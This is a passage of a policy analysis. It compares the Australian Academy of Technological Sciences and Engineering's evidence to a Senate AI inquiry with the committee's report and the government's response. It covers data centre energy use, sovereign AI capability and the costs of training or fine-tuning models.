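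ATSE raised its concern about electricity mainly in its section on schools. Because AI uses so much power, ATSE wanted education departments to choose energy-efficient technology, reduce electronic waste and buy equipment that lasts longer. Better equipment would reduce waste but would hardly affect AI's electricity use, most of which occurs in data centres that schools don't control. Elsewhere, ATSE mentioned only briefly that AI depends on a larger energy supply.

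The committee discussed data centres in the sixth chapter of its report. It heard projections that their share of Australia's energy use could grow from around 5% to as much as 15% by 2030, but warned that such estimates are uncertain. It was also concerned about the water used for cooling, and wanted new centres built in places with enough water and renewable power.

The committee doubted that greater efficiency would solve the problem of AI's energy use. Research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that data centres' energy demand stayed fairly stable between 2015 and 2019 even though their workload tripled. From 2020, the efficiency gains shrank while the use of AI grew. The committee expected further gains to slow the growth in energy use but not stop it. The same limit applies to ATSE's proposal, since efficient technology in schools saves little energy if schools use much more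 AI.

In Recommendation 13, the committee asked the government to take a "coordinated, holistic approach" to AI infrastructure, so that its growth is sustainable, gives Australians value and serves the national interest. This is much broader than ATSE's sixth recommendation but just as vague. The committee called complete information on AI's environmental effects "critical" for planning, yet it did not recommend that companies report their energy or water use.

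In its April 2026 response, the government said it was working with the states on voluntary principles for data centres and on ways to coordinate approvals for projects that follow them. The mandatory standards it announced in July would go further. For schools, the response lists A$5 million for trials of generative AI, mainly to reduce teachers' workloads, and a national framework from December 2023, before the inquiry began. The response includes nothing on longer-lasting or more efficient school equipment. ATSE addressed data centres directly in its October 2026 submission to the Prime Minister's department.

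## Where did ATSE stand on sovereign AI capability?

ATSE told the committee nothing about sovereign AI capability, meaning a country's ability to use, adapt, run and govern AI for its own needs without depending on foreign suppliers. ATSE's submission never uses the term, and none of its six recommendations deals with the subject. The committee devoted one of its thirteen recommendations to sovereign AI capability, along with most of the third chapter of its report, *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, which the Parliament of Australia published online.

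### Investment in key industries

ATSE's evidence comes closest to addressing sovereign AI capability in its first recommendation, which calls for government investment in AI in key industries such as health care and finance. ATSE focused mostly on organisations that use AI. Its examples include public servants cutting costs, companies tailoring products to customers, and safer cars. A hospital that bought all its AI from an American company would fit the recommendation.

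ATSE touched on building AI, calling for investment in infrastructure, without specifying what kind, and for more scientists and engineers to develop AI products. But it argued that AI brings benefits quickly because it "does not necessarily require new infrastructure", provided that hardware and enough energy are available. That is true for a business that subscribes to an AI service, but training a large model takes a lot of computing power.

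ATSE's warning about "an inability to generate independent assessments of AI technology" comes closer to the idea of sovereignty, because a country that cannot test foreign products has to trust the companies selling them. However, the warning is in the part about small businesses, and ATSE went on to praise training schemes rather than propose a testing body. The warning is therefore weak evidence that ATSE was calling for sovereign capability.

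Science & Technology Australia, in a submission dated the same day, made sovereign capability the first of its nine recommendations. It called the failure to develop this capability "the biggest risk Australia is facing", and wanted deep investment in fundamental research, the workforce, digital infrastructure and regulation. It compared $39.9 million for AI in the 2024–25 federal budget with $2.7 billion over five years in Canada and $10.6 billion by 2027 in South Korea. The comparison probably makes Australia look worse than it was, because the Australian figure seems to leave out research grants. The committee quoted the submission and listed it first among seven that described sovereign capability as a key strategy, but did not include ATSE's in that list.

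### What ATSE said outside the inquiry

ATSE had taken a position two years earlier. Its vision statement *Strategic investment in Australia's artificial intelligence capacity* (July 2022) proposed a national plan for fundamental AI research, partly to advance the country's "sovereign AI capabilities". The government was putting most of its new AI money into commercialising research. ATSE objected that Australia's AI industry relied almost entirely on research and technology from abroad, even though the country had at least 18 world-leading research groups. It asked for about $100 million a year for fundamental research, on top of roughly $124 million already committed, but did not show how it had calculated the request.

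The 2024 submission does not cite the vision statement, but it lists ATSE's *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2023), which summarises the statement and links to it. In that submission, dated 20 October 2023, ATSE asked the state to invest in AI research and development for finance, manufacturing, health and agriculture, and wanted a long-term plan that covered computing infrastructure. In its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence* (2023), which went to South Australia's parliament on 18 August, ATSE made a similar request for defence, space, and food and wine.

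Neither state submission uses the word "sovereign", but both say more about building AI than ATSE's Senate evidence does. Both also claim that developing AI needs relatively little upfront capital. This may be true for a company that adapts someone else's model, but the costs the committee later heard about show that it isn't true of training a large one.

ATSE made sovereignty its main theme only in 2025, nine months after the committee had reported. *Made in Australia*, an ATSE action statement of 22 August 2025, defines sovereign AI as capability "developed, publicly owned, operated and controlled by Australians". ATSE proposed five to seven government-owned "AI factories", which would offer computing power and data storage to researchers, small companies and public bodies. The whole program would cost $4.5 billion to $5 billion over five years and would eventually include platforms for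 training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build other systems. ATSE was concerned that if foreign companies owned all the major facilities, Australians would face restricted access and higher prices.

ATSE's definition then changed twice. In the investment blueprint it wrote with Kearney in November 2025, ATSE counted private Australian companies as well as public bodies. ATSE's *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), which went to a different Senate committee on 1 September, drops ownership from the definition. It uses the wording that CSIRO gave the Select Committee in 2024, when ATSE's own evidence left the subject out. Ownership is still in the submission's first recommendation, which is for investment in "Australian-owned and managed AI infrastructure, models and datasets". These differences affect what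 the government would pay for, because a model built by a private Australian start-up would count as sovereign under the November definition but not under the August one.

ATSE also argued in the blueprint and the 2026 submission that a sovereign model need not cost billions. Its example was Switzerland, which had trained an open-source model on infrastructure costing about A$70 million a year. The blueprint compares the larger Swiss model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the Swiss model was behind the frontier. Such a model could still be useful for sensitive government data, where control may matter more than performance.

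### The committee's two meanings

The committee used "sovereign capability" in a broad sense and a narrow one. The broad sense came from CSIRO, which defined it as the ability of a country's governments, industry and society to meet their needs with a technology "in the absence of any inputs sourced from other countries". For AI, CSIRO included:

- powerful computers and secure data storage
- skilled technical workers
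- datasets for training or adapting models
- the ability to manage and regulate how Australians use the models

Taken literally, the definition sets an impossible standard, because the computers in CSIRO's own cost estimates run on chips from Nvidia, an American company. CSIRO was more realistic in a March 2024 report, which the committee also quotes. It described sovereign capability as being able to manage how a model is used, and to keep the economy going if the model became too expensive, changed abruptly or was no longer available. Sometimes that would mean building a model in Australia, and sometimes just having the skills and alternatives to manage a foreign one.

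According to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, the United States limited the use of the most advanced models to its own nationals in 2026, and Australian researchers and companies lost access. This greatly strengthens the case for having alternatives to foreign models, but it doesn't show that Australia could build an equivalent. A weaker local model would have replaced only part of what Australian researchers lost.

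The narrow sense refers to a particular model, such as a "sovereign" large language model. Nicholas Davis, a professor of emerging technology at the University of Technology Sydney, told the committee that such a model could have one or more of three features: a government controls it for its own secure use, it is trained on national data and values for national purposes, or it is built from scratch in a way that lets the government see the data and the process.

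### The cost of a model

CSIRO told the committee that a single Nvidia H100, then a leading chip for training AI, cost about A$40,000 to A$50,000, and a server holding eight of them cost about A$450,000. Outside estimates suggested that OpenAI had used 10,000 chips to train its recent ChatGPT models. An Australian project on that scale would need 1,250 servers, costing about A$563 million, and other costs would bring the total close to A$1 billion.

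The cheaper approach was to fine-tune an existing model by training it further on Australian data. CSIRO estimated that this would take 50 servers and cost about $100 million in all.

The second estimate looks high beside the first. Fifty servers at A$450,000 each cost A$22.5 million, so other expenses would be more than three times the price of the hardware. In the larger project, they would be less than 80% of the hardware price. At that ratio, fine-tuning would cost about A$40 million. Adapting a model may therefore save more than the committee suggested, although some expenses, such as staff and data preparation, don't shrink with the number of servers, and the committee gives no breakdown.

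Both estimates also include the cost of computers that could train other models afterwards. But $1 billion was the price of matching models OpenAI had already released by 2024. ATSE's blueprint puts the cost of Stargate, an American program to build AI infrastructure, at more than A$760 billion.

### Van den Hengel and Davis on building one

Anton van den Hengel, the chair of the Kingston AI Group, wanted Australia to build its own large language model. He told the July 2024 hearing that the main reason to build one was to create the infrastructure for an AI industry, and that the finished model would be "a subsidiary benefit". He also argued that profits from Google, Facebook and Uber already go overseas, and that products built on foreign models could send profits from mining and agriculture overseas too.

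Davis advised the government against a "moonshot-style effort" to create an Australian foundation model. Davis recommended that it instead support a range of policies for developing and using AI, and commission independent experts to study whether extending Australia's capabilities was desirable and feasible.

Davis and van den Hengel both thought the main benefits of a sovereign model would be skilled jobs, innovation and knowledge of how to develop and run such systems. Van den Hengel wanted private companies to build the model for commercial reasons, with government help, rather than have the government build it. The two differed over whether Australia should commit to a model before anyone had established that it would be worth the cost.

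Engineers would learn from building a model even if few people used it. But van den Hengel's other argument, that a model would keep profits in Australia, depends on winning customers from foreign competitors, and other evidence made that look unlikely. Monash University told the committee that Australia had no large initiative that could compete with the big technology companies, and proposed an open model built by an international group of governments and public scientists. The Australian Research Data Commons, which supports research data infrastructure, warned that a model that was not globally competitive would not deliver the benefits its supporters wanted.

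The remaining argument is that Australia would learn from the project, but it could gain much of the same experience by fine-tuning existing models or training small specialised ones. Davis therefore had the better case on the evidence before the committee. Van den Hengel might reply that people can learn to run a full-scale system only by working on a full-scale project. That is probably true, but such a project would be an expensive way to train them.

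### Recommendation 4

The committee's position was close to Davis's. It worried about the extremely high cost of foundation models, the difficulty of competing with global companies and the risk of commercial failure. It also agreed with the Productivity Commission, which had advised in January 2024 that Australia's comparative advantage did not lie in general-purpose models. The government should instead concentrate on bespoke models and on applications built on other companies' models.

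In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to "continue to increase" its financial and non-financial support for sovereign AI capability, focusing on existing areas of comparative advantage and "unique First Nations perspectives". It did not name a sum or choose the areas, although the Tech Council of Australia had suggested business software, financial technology, quantum computing and biotechnology. Nor did it explain the reference to First Nations perspectives in the chapter.

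ATSE's first recommendation overlaps with this one, since both could lead to public money for products such as a specialised medical AI tool. But the committee wanted to strengthen Australian suppliers where they already had an advantage, while ATSE chose industries for what they could gain from using AI.

McGrath and Reynolds, the two Coalition senators, responded to Recommendation 4 in one sentence, saying they "note the importance of developing a robust sovereign AI capability". They may have chosen "note" deliberately, because they wrote that they "support" several of the other recommendations. They took no position on whether the government should spend more.

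### What the government offered

The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 presented "building sovereign capability in AI" as part of Future Made in Australia, the government's wider industry policy. In its April 2026 reply to the committee, the government neither accepted nor rejected Recommendation 4, but took a similar approach. It saw Australia's competitive edge in "niche, high-value AI applications" for fields such as health care, agriculture and advanced manufacturing, and it did not propose a national foundation model.

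Besides the AI Accelerator, the reply lists $1 billion for critical technologies (including AI) through the National Reconstruction Fund, $362 million in research and industry grants, and $47 million to train graduates. The government describes all three as existing support. It was also considering opening valuable public datasets for trial AI projects, an option the committee had raised on condition that the government protect privacy.

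The government's example of sovereignty is GovAI, a service launched in July 2025 that lets public servants develop AI tools on a secure platform based in Australia. Keeping the platform onshore gives the government more control over its data. But the reply does not identify the models that run on the platform, and if they are foreign, the government could still lose access to them.

In *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025), a statement published the day the Plan was released, ATSE welcomed the Accelerator, the $1 billion and the promise on datasets, but criticised the Plan for lacking a commitment to "truly sovereign AI capabilities". ATSE claimed that investing in home-grown AI tools, trained on Australian data in Australian-owned facilities, could raise gross domestic product by up to 8% over the next decade.

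ATSE's blueprint does not support that claim. The 8% is the blueprint's upper estimate for the effect of AI as a whole, and about three-quarters of the gain would come from existing businesses adopting AI, whoever makes it. In its September 2026 submission, ATSE put the benefit of the extra $5 billion in public investment at A$25 billion to A$45 billion a year by 2034, well under half of the blueprint's total. That would still be an excellent return if the model is right, though ATSE acknowledged that the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions.
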